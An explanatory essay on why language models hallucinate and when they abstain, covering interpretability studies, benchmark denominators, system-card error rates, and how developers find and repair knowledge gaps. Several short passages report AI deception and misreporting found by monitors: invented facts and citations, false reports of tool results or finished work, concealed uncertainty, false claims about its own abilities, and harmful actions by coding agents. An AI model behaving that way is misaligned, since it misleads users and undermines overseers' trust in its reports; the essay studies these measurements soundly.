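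Training has had mixed results too. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reviews experiments, including one in which researchers put the threshold in the prompt during reinforcement learning, but the model's decisions still barely depended on it. Separate models, each trained for a single penalty, did better when the penalty was high. Other attempts produced a model that always abstained. So a model that abstains more may not have learned to weigh its confidence against the stakes.

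### The signal that holds back an answer

To say it does not know at the right times, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for one in small versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, open models from Google and Meta (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

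They then used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one was active for LeBron James and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented player Wilson Brown and a made-up song called "Turquoise Submarine".

These features affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model refused almost every time. When they removed the feature's influence from the weights, refusals dropped sharply. Strengthening the known-entity feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the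 larger models.

The unknown-entity feature also reduces attention to the name in later parts of the network, which makes it harder for them to retrieve facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any chat training. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal of familiarity to a new behaviour, refusal.

Circuit tracing, which maps how features activate and suppress one another, shows a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. When the model works as a chatbot, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. If researchers activate the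 "known answer" features themselves, the model assigns Batkin a more or less random sport, such as chess.

The arrangement fails when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When researchers suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer. This may help to explain the invented references that the statistical bound doesn't cover, since people usually ask for papers by authors whose names appear often.

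The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. The researchers had to make changes much larger than the signals that occur naturally, and strengthening the "unknown name" features alone did not stop the model from naming Jordan's sport.

### A familiar name is not a known fact

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, July 2026) measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It tested them on famous, obscure and invented names, with 42 of each kind in each of four categories. Given one famous and one obscure but real athlete, a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell which was which at least 99.8% of the time, even in the smallest model.

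The models almost never used this signal. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. The prompt asked for a single sentence, which may have discouraged caveats but still allowed the models to answer "I don't know."

Familiarity was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When omissions were not counted as errors, the smallest model answered correctly in all five attempts for 6 of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest for 33. The small models often identified the person correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Brzezinka found no internal measure that reliably separated right from wrong answers about famous athletes. Ferrando and colleagues had a little more success with a feature linked to uncertainty,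 which ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a compatible result for a small model of classical Chinese. The model's internal statistics could in principle have supported expressions of uncertainty, but it never used them that way. It learned phrases of doubt from its training text only as a matter of style. This suggests that developers have to teach a model when to say "I don't know", so the rewards used in post-training have a good deal of influence.

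### Obscure items and invented ones

Models seem better at declining questions about things that do not exist than about things that are real but obscure. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Only artworks and research papers allow a direct comparison, because only those two fields had questions about both invented items (100 in total) and obscure real ones (another 100). The real artworks included "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, and the invented ones included "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte. In both fields, models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the real ones.

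Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure one usually leaves some. The obscure item puts the model in a "dangerous middle zone" where a guess has some chance of being right, so training encourages it to guess.

If that is correct, a model should represent obscure and invented items differently. Brzezinka's results support this to some extent. Given one obscure and one invented athlete, the classifier told them apart 82% to 91% of the time. But invented names may also sound different from real ones, even when they are about the same length, and Brzezinka could not fully separate this from partial familiarity. The artworks have the same problem, since a title like "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" sounds made up and a model might decline to answer for that reason alone.

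A cleaner test would use real artworks and papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, since these have authentic names but no trace in the training data. If models abstained on them as often as on invented items, traces in the training data would be the more likely explanation. Ferrando and colleagues ran part of this test on 283 songs released after the cutoff. The unknown-entity features were active more often for these songs and the known-entity features less often, as the explanation predicts. But the test did not measure whether the models declined to answer.

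The claim about incentives is harder to support. A partly familiar name could weaken the default refusal, as Karpathy's name did, without the model estimating its chance of being right. One of the published questions asks for the DOI of a paper with six citations. A DOI is a long identification code, and a model that hasn't memorised it has almost no chance of guessing it. If models guessed only when a guess might be right, they should abstain much more often on such questions than on questions about the year of publication. Fan and colleagues do not report that comparison.

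The results on reasoning also suggest that whether a model abstains depends on more than what it has learned. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more when it reasoned before answering, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's model abstained less. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning settings are modes of a single model, so a difference in what it had learned can't explain the change.

### Wrong answers when the model has the facts

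Two 2026 papers dispute that missing knowledge causes most of these errors. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions that each describe one of two similar scientists and end with a detail that rules the other out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" cannot be Einstein, so the answer must be the other candidate, Enrico Fermi. When the question offered only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. In many of these errors, the model had the relevant facts right when asked about them separately.

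Hu and colleagues explain this as competition between associations. "Special relativity" appears so often near "Einstein" in training text that the link can outweigh the word "not". The same happens with everyday questions. Many models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to get there too. On 500 questions of this kind, Gemini made 18 mistakes and DeepSeek made 182.

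In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by changing the training data. They invented 50 pairs of people, gave three models further training on facts about them, and varied how often one fact appeared with one person rather than the other. The more often a fact appeared with a person, the more the models favoured that person when the fact came up later. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. This is good evidence that frequency can bias an answer, at least for invented people and brief extra training.

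These results are weaker evidence about abstention, because Hu and colleagues made the model choose between two options and so it could not decline. The car wash mistake is also better classed as a reasoning error. But the results suggest a limit to any safeguard based on familiarity. Einstein's name is extremely familiar, so a signal that responds to unfamiliar names would not stop a wrong answer about him. Tong and colleagues accordingly treat missing knowledge as only one of four sources of hallucination, alongside false beliefs learned in training, distracting associations in the question, and answers that change from one attempt to the next.

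## How often are deployed models wrong, and what do the published rates measure?

Published hallucination rates vary widely, even for a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document in which the company describes the model and the tests it ran before release, contains rates from 0.7% to 40% for GPT-5-thinking. Later that year, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put the rate for GPT-5 at 81% in *AA-Omniscience*. These figures can all be right because the testers asked different questions, allowed a search tool in only some tests, and divided the number of errors by different totals.

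### Questions, tools and denominators

The lowest figures come from LongFact, a public set of prompts that ask for detailed accounts of a concept or an object. A second set, FActScore, asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI had its o3 model list the factual claims in each answer and check them on the web in batches of ten. OpenAI published the results in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. On LongFact's concept prompts, GPT-5-thinking got 0.7% of its claims wrong with a browser and 1.1% without. On biographies, it got 1.0% wrong with a browser and 3.7% without. The browser made more difference to o3, which got 5.7% of its biographical claims wrong with it and 24.2% without.

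The 40% figure comes from SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions on which GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini differed so much. The model had no web access this time. Each question also required one particular fact, whereas LongFact, like *WildHallucinations*, lets a model stick to details it knows.

The published SimpleQA rates are shares of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. OpenAI describes the test as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers, but if the rates counted only attempts, each model's right and wrong shares would add up to 100%. For GPT-5-thinking-mini they add up to 48%. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, OpenAI defines the hallucination rate on this test more clearly, by whether the model answered the question incorrectly.

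The table shows what happens to four models' SimpleQA results when the same wrong answers are divided by three different totals.

| Model | Right, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Wrong, % of questions answered | Wrong, % of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 42 | 89 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 54 | 33 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 74 | 35 |
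| o3 | 54 | 46 | 46 | 100 |

The nano model has a lower error rate than the full GPT-5-thinking when all questions are counted, but nearly three-quarters of the answers it gives are wrong. The second rate is the relevant one for someone who has just received an answer from it. The last column measures how readily a model gives an answer when it doesn't have the right one. o3 has the worst possible score there because it never declined to answer.

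### The measurement on ChatGPT's production traffic

In August 2025 OpenAI tested four models on prompts representative of ChatGPT production traffic, with browsing on, as it is by default in ChatGPT. A grading model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for major and minor errors. The results are in the system card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

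| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The GPT-5-main row matters most for ordinary use because GPT-5's router sent most questions to that fast model and the harder ones to GPT-5-thinking. Most replies therefore came from a model that made a major error in 11.6% of its responses, while GPT-5-thinking's 4.8% rate applied to a minority.

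ChatGPT users were sending roughly 4 billion requests for information a week in mid-2025, according to the study by Chatterji and colleagues. If GPT-5-main had answered all of them and made major errors in 11.6% of its replies, about 460 million replies a week would have contained a major error. The true number could be well above or below that, because the 11.6% covers all kinds of prompts, and requests for information may be easier or harder than the rest.

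GPT-5-thinking's two error rates, 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses, are close because the claim-level rate includes minor errors and the response-level rate counts only major ones. If both counted the same errors, the response-level rate should be much higher, since each response contains seven or eight claims. The chart doesn't show how many responses contained an error of any kind, but the share can be bounded. With 7.2 correct claims per response and 4.5% of claims wrong, GPT-5-thinking made about 0.34 wrong claims per response. At most, then, about 34% of responses contained an error, if no response contained more than one. The share was lower if errors clustered, but at least the 4.8% with a major error. By the same calculation, o3 and GPT-4o each averaged about one wrong claim per response.

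A model can also reduce its errors by saying less, but this explains little of GPT-5-thinking's improvement over o3. Its claim-level error rate was 65% lower than o3's, while it made about 6% fewer correct claims per response (last column of the table).

To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

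These findings don't fit an ordinary sample of GPT-5-thinking's claims. The grader rejected only 4.5% of those, so it could have flagged an error that a person didn't in at most 4.5% of cases. The remaining disagreements, 20.5% of cases, would have to be claims that people rejected and the grader accepted, which is the opposite of what OpenAI describes. The checked claims probably included far more rejected ones than usual. That is a sensible way to test a grader, but it means that nobody can convert the 75% agreement rate into a margin of error for the 4.5%. It also gives little information about errors that the grader missed. Comparisons between the four models are safer, because the same grader was used for all of them.

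These rates were measured with one safeguard, the search tool, turned on, so a developer who uses GPT-5-thinking without search shouldn't expect the same figures. The rates also include reasoning mistakes, which don't come from knowledge gaps.

### How the series changed after GPT-5

OpenAI ran a similar test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking performed as well as its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI also used a classifier to identify the prompts in five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were wrong in each field.

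The news site Aigazine reported the overall figures from the card. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of responses. For GPT-5.1 Thinking the figures were 1.5% and 8.8%, and for GPT-5 Thinking 1.1% and 7.3%.

In August, GPT-5's error rates were 4.5% at the claim level and 4.8% at the response level. By December, its claim-level rate had fallen by three-quarters, while its response-level rate had risen by half. OpenAI retests older models in their latest versions, but a better or worse version should move both rates in the same direction. More likely, the prompts changed or the grader began to split answers into more claims. One error is 12.5% of the claims if a grader splits an answer into 8, but 3.3% if it splits the same answer into 30. In December's side-by-side test, GPT-5.2's claim-level rate was about a quarter lower than GPT-5's, so the drop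 from 4.5% for GPT-5 in August to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 in December does not show a fivefold improvement.

The test settings also favored the model. OpenAI said it ran GPT-5.2 with search on and reasoning effort at the maximum, which few people use for everyday questions such as when a tax return is due. With those settings, it reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1.

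OpenAI published one figure from live traffic, whereas the other tests used prompts that resemble it. Before releasing GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI tried it on a share of real conversations and used automatic monitors to check its reasoning for signs of deception. The monitors found deception in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's category includes invented facts and citations, and answers that are more confident than the reasoning behind them. It also includes false reports about what a tool returned, which have little to do with knowledge gaps. It excludes honest mistakes, such as a wrong date that the model's reasoning also treats as correct.

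The same model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, did much worse than GPT-5.1 when information was missing. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images and counted how often the models answered anyway. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8% of the time. With looser instructions it answered 54% of the time. GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time either way. So a model can improve on everyday traffic while getting worse at reporting that something is missing, and one line in a prompt can change how often it answers by about 35 percentage points.

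By August 2026 OpenAI was using harder prompts. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports hallucination tests for updated versions of two ChatGPT models, Sol and the smaller Luna. The tests use three sets of prompts: ones that represent real conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where a wrong answer can do real harm. A grading model with web access again looked for errors, and OpenAI measured the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one.

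Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Luna made more than 60% fewer on the high-stakes questions but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets. The Luna result may matter to more people, since Sol went to paying subscribers and Luna was apparently the new default for everyone else.

OpenAI warns that the rates on these sets don't reflect how often ChatGPT is wrong in production. It chose prompts that models are likely to fail on, so that researchers can see progress. A 60% reduction can also leave very different levels of risk, since it could mean that errors fell from 20% of responses to 8%, or from 2% to 0.8%.

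The flagged conversations may also favour the newer model, because OpenAI chose them for the failures of older ones. Alpaca was at the same disadvantage as these older models in *HaluEval-Wild*. The flagged conversations also contain only errors that users noticed. But Sol's reduction was about as large on the first set, which OpenAI did not select in this way, so selection can't account for most of it.

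A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported hallucination results on the flagged conversations alone. It measures whether the model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, most clearly at low-reasoning settings. OpenAI again cautions that production rates should be much lower than the rates on these conversations.

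Testing on hard cases makes sense because, when 99% of claims are correct, a further improvement hardly shows in a typical sample. But because the tests use hard cases, neither 2026 card gives ChatGPT users an error rate for ordinary questions.

### AA-Omniscience and the meaning of its hallucination rate

The 81% for GPT-5 comes from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from different developers. The original version has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Artificial Analysis tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The models answer only from what they learned in training. In the prompt, Artificial Analysis instructs them to answer only if they are confident, because giving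 no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, for which the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, Jackson and colleagues define two measures:

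net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the kind of penalty Kalai and colleagues recommend, set for a confidence threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that knows a great deal can still have a very high rate.

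The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, though readers easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* defines it as "the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts", which taken literally would be 100% for every model. Gemini 3 Pro led the test in November 2025. It answered 53% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it was wrong on 88% of the remaining 47%, or about 41% of all questions.

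The two tests' results for GPT-5 also roughly agree once they use the same denominator. On one, it answered 39% of the questions correctly, so its 81% hallucination rate, which covers only the other questions, means it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking was wrong on 40% of all questions and on 89% of those it didn't get right.

A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful. As of September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. It must have given wrong answers to very few of the questions it couldn't get right, presumably by declining the rest. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests.

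A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points above Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Opus 5 answered more often when unsure, but it must also have got many more questions right. If Opus 4.8 had answered 50% of the questions correctly, Opus 5 would have needed to answer 59% correctly to gain those 7 points.

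The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. Its figures from the start of November 2026, which predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, include two models with almost identical net scores.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right, % of all questions | 68 | about 48 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong, % of questions not answered correctly) | about 70 | 4 |
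| Wrong, % of all questions | about 22 | about 2 |
| Net score | 46 | about 46 |

Out of 1,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 680 right and about 220 wrong. Gemini 4 Argon gets about 480 right and 20 wrong, and it declines or partially answers the other 500. Fable gives about 200 more right answers and about 200 more wrong ones, so the two models have the same net score (right answers minus wrong ones).

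Fable and Argon tie only because the test deducts exactly one point for a mistake. With no deduction, Fable leads by 68 to 48. With a three-point deduction, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Fable scores 2 and Argon about 42. Fable is more useful to someone who will look up every answer anyway, such as a quiz writer collecting ideas. But a clerk who pastes answers into letters without checking them would send out about eleven times as many false ones with Fable as with Argon.

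A model can also avoid most errors without giving up much knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

These percentages don't measure error rates in everyday use. Artificial Analysis chose difficult questions and turned search off, which both raise error rates. It also told the models that they could abstain and that a wrong answer was worse than abstaining, instructions that most users never give. The test is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an office will receive a false answer.

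### What outsiders cannot check

The hallucination rate OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra changed twice in little more than a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page announcing the model on 3 September. In the first copies, Astra's rate was 4.2%. By the time most people could open the page, it was 2%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the evening of the next day, both rates had returned to their original values. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model and the setup.

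A difference of a few percentage points is as large as the 4.2% rate. Readers could work out part of the uncertainty if they knew how many questions the test contained. Chance alone would give a margin of about 4 points either way with 100 questions, and about 1.2 points with 1,000. But the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives hardly any details of this test and omits the number of questions.

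The 4.2% may measure false claims about Astra's own abilities rather than errors about the world. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the figure as an "internal hallucination benchmark" in a table on alignment, among tests of whether the model stays within its limits. The announcement also reports that on a "capability-hallucination" test, Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. This is probably the same test, since Sol's 12.2% is 2.9 times Astra's 4.2%. If so, the rate covers statements such as a false claim to have access to a tool, and doesn't measure how often Astra gets a birthday or a drug dose wrong.

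Outsiders can repeat some of the other tests. The LongFact and FActScore prompts are public, and OpenAI published the instructions it gave the grader. Artificial Analysis has released part of its question set and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on the answers. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This is decent evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised the public part.

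For the August 2025 production measurement, the section on hallucinations doesn't give the number of prompts or a rule for telling a major error from a minor one. OpenAI can't publish its users' conversations, but it could publish both of these details and explain what changed between cards. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, has similarly asked for an industry norm that developers explain what changed in a test when they revise a score.

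An independent estimate would need real questions, current models and the search tool that users have. *WildHallucinations* comes closest, but Zhao and colleagues took only the names of subjects from real chats, and the models they tested are now old. Researchers could run whole WildChat conversations through current chatbots with search turned on and have people check a sample of the replies. The sample would share WildChat's weaknesses, but anyone could inspect the number of prompts, the grading rules and the errors.

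## How do developers find and close the gaps that users uncover?

Unlike outside researchers, developers have the logs of their own chatbots. Some conversations in those logs show that a model didn't know something, but they are hard to find among billions of messages.

### From logs to a list of gaps

Suppose several people ask a chatbot for the finest resolution of the Bruker Vertex 70V, the laboratory spectrometer that came up in WildChat. One presses thumbs-down and writes that the manual gives a different figure. Another asks the question three different ways. The chatbot apologizes to someone else. In one conversation, the search tool finds nothing relevant, but the chatbot answers anyway.

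A program can search the logs for all of these signs, but each sign also turns up conversations that have nothing to do with gaps in the model's knowledge. Some people press thumbs-down because they dislike the tone, and others rephrase a question because they left something out. *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (2025) sorts the faults in programmers' messages to ChatGPT into four types: missing background such as an error log, missing technical details such as the programming language, vague instructions, and several problems mixed together. New knowledge wouldn't help the model with any of these, so the developer should set these conversations aside.

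The developer then groups the remaining questions by subject. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes a two-step method for this, which it applied to machine-generated test questions. A language model first proposes a short list of categories for the whole collection, then must assign each question to the closest one. This forced choice is a weakness for finding gaps, because a question about a new subject is put in an existing category.

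OpenAI used a similar method to group cases in which its monitor had flagged GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking for misbehaving while working as coding agents. It defined each group by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flagged cases. The other 13.6% didn't fit any group. In a search for knowledge gaps, such cases would deserve a close look.

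A developer who finds a group of wrong answers about spectrometers still has to work out what to repair. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from users of a supercomputing centre, using a collection of user guides and vendor documents. The system logs each question and answer, along with the passages it retrieved, its tool calls and a retrieval score. When an answer fails, another part of the system uses this record to assign one of five causes: knowledge, retrieval, prompt, model or tools. A knowledge failure means the collection lacks the information, while a retrieval failure means the collection has it but the search didn't pass it to the model. Only knowledge failures lead to new documentation. The rest go to the teams that run the faulty components.

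When a model answers from memory, the developer has to distinguish facts the model never learned from facts it can't recall. The storage and recall tests by Calderon and colleagues can do this, and their results suggest that many complaints about well-documented subjects come from recall failures.

Finally, someone who knows spectrometers reviews a sample from the group, determines the right answer, and removes complaints in which the model was right.

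### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI uses complaints to test newer models as well as to find problems. It takes conversations that users flagged for factual errors, removes identifying details, and has newer models respond to them. For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI counted how many responses contained any factual error and how many repeated the flagged one.

The two measures can give different results. If a user flagged a wrong birthday and the new model gives a different wrong birthday, it passes the second measure but fails the first. A model can also correct the flagged error but leave others the user never noticed.

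Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, most clearly at very low reasoning settings. This matters for ordinary users because OpenAI says the lowest settings account for the vast majority of ChatGPT use. Two smaller models released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, also did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on both. OpenAI expects error rates to be much higher on flagged conversations than in production.

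Earlier results show that the measures can diverge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the version of Sol released in July made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI may have fixed the kinds of error that users report and left most others in place, or Sol may simply have made different mistakes. A published count of errors per response would help settle this, because the first measure counts a response with one error the same as a response with five.

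Longer answers can also hide progress. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The 23% probably refers to a drop in the share of wrong claims, since a model that is already right more than 81% of the time can't become 23% more accurate. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. About 26% more claims would be enough, because 1.26 times as many claims at 77% of the old error rate would produce 97% as many errors.

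### The errors that nobody reports

Users report only the errors they recognise, so complaints come mostly from people who were not misled. Someone who owns a Vertex 70V may notice a wrong figure for its resolution, but a student who has never seen one copies the figure into an essay.

This can distort a developer's list. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 false answers, most of them about obscure subjects, and one in ten users who recognise an error reports it.

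| | Familiar subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Share that users recognise | 50% | 2% |
| Errors recognised | 1,000 | 160 |
| Errors reported | 100 | 16 |

Obscure subjects account for 80% of the false answers but only 14% of the reports. A developer who ranks repairs by the number of complaints will therefore work mainly on subjects that users know well. Tests on flagged conversations have the same bias, so we can't tell from Astra's improvement whether it makes fewer of the errors that users miss. A drop in complaints is also ambiguous, because a model that only became more convincing would receive fewer too.

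Random audits can catch errors that users miss. Reviewers take a random sample of replies and look up every factual claim, whether or not the user complained. If they checked only the claims that seemed wrong to them, they would miss the same errors as the users.

An audit measures the overall error rate well but is poor at finding rare gaps. If 5% of replies contain a major error, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 such replies, and the estimate will have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But if only one conversation in 100,000 concerns spectrometers, the auditors would need about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one. It makes more sense to sample a fixed number of replies from each subject group and weight the results by how common each group is.

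OpenAI already has most of what such an audit needs. For the July version of Sol, it took a uniform random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used another model to label deceptive behaviour in the results. Concealed uncertainty fell by 10% compared with GPT-5.5, and false reports of finished work fell by about 30%. Fabricated facts were very rare, though OpenAI says its labelling model is less precise on these.

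When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5. A behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 might be estimated at 15 or 7. The method is also designed to detect deception, so it misses honest mistakes. OpenAI could find those mistakes by giving the same random sample to the fact-checking grader with web access that it used for its August tests.

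Privacy rules limit any audit of this kind. OpenAI sampled only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, and it excluded conversations that mix text with images or other media. If people who ask about their health or their employer opt out more often, the audit will miss more of the gaps in those subjects.

Removing identifying details can also cause errors. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking in a similar test, but OpenAI suspected that its de-identification process had produced false alarms and affected the two models differently. If the process deletes a name from the user's message, for example, and the model's reply contains a name, a grader may conclude that the model invented it. This would probably happen most often with questions about little-known people. A developer can have a model sort private messages so that fewer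 people read them, as Chatterji and colleagues did, but someone still has to check a sample of the model's work.

### Retraining, editing and adding documents

Developers can close many gaps caused by the knowledge cutoff by retraining on newer data, but new gaps form about anything that happens after those data end. Retraining helps less with rarely discussed topics, because newer web text covers them thinly too. For example, two more web pages about the Vertex 70V may not improve a model's answers about it.

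Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model. The developer finds the weights that contribute most to a particular answer and calculates a small change to them that produces a different answer. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it can also alter other facts that the same weights help to store. The edit also may not correct the answers to related questions. If the Jeyam Driving School gets a new owner, an edited model might name her correctly but still fail to say which school she owns.

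Research on unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, suggests what side effects editing may have. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* generated questions to expose the damage left by three unlearning methods, including questions about everyday life and history, far from the drug and safety topics most closely related to the removed material. Editing may do less damage because it replaces a fact instead of removing it, but a developer who edits a fact should still test the model on unrelated subjects as well as on the corrected answer.

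Connecting a model to a document collection doesn't change its weights, so it can't damage what the model has learned. It also works for local and private facts that no training text contains, such as a driving school's opening hours. In *AskALCF*, a confirmed knowledge gap leads to a proposed change in the documentation, and the people responsible for the affected files must approve the change before the system can use it. Approval matters because one mistaken page could lead to the same wrong answer for everyone who asks. The repair works only where the model has access to the collection and the search finds the right page.

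### Fine-tuning on the missing facts

Once experts have answered the questions that a model got wrong, the developer can fine-tune the model on those questions and answers. A short round of this training costs far less than a new pretraining run, but it can make the model less reliable about facts it already knew.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) tested this on factual questions that a model had to answer from memory. The researchers fine-tuned models on varying proportions of examples that contained new facts and examples consistent with the model's existing knowledge. The models learned the new facts significantly more slowly than the consistent examples, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned them.

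A linear rise means that even a small number of new facts does some harm. If learning 1,000 new facts lowered a model's accuracy by 2 points, for example, learning 3,000 would lower it by about 6. Stopping the training early would avoid much of the harm, because the model learns the new facts last. Stopping early is useful to a developer who only wants to teach a style of answering, but it doesn't help one who wants to fill a gap, because the model won't have learned the missing facts.

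*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong answers to questions outside a model's knowledge tended to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned to give exact figures for unfamiliar instruments would therefore learn to give exact figures for other unfamiliar instruments too.

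*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) looks more closely at the cause. It cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in irrelevant contexts. It criticises earlier studies for focusing on question answering and for mixing different types of knowledge in training, which its own experiments separate.

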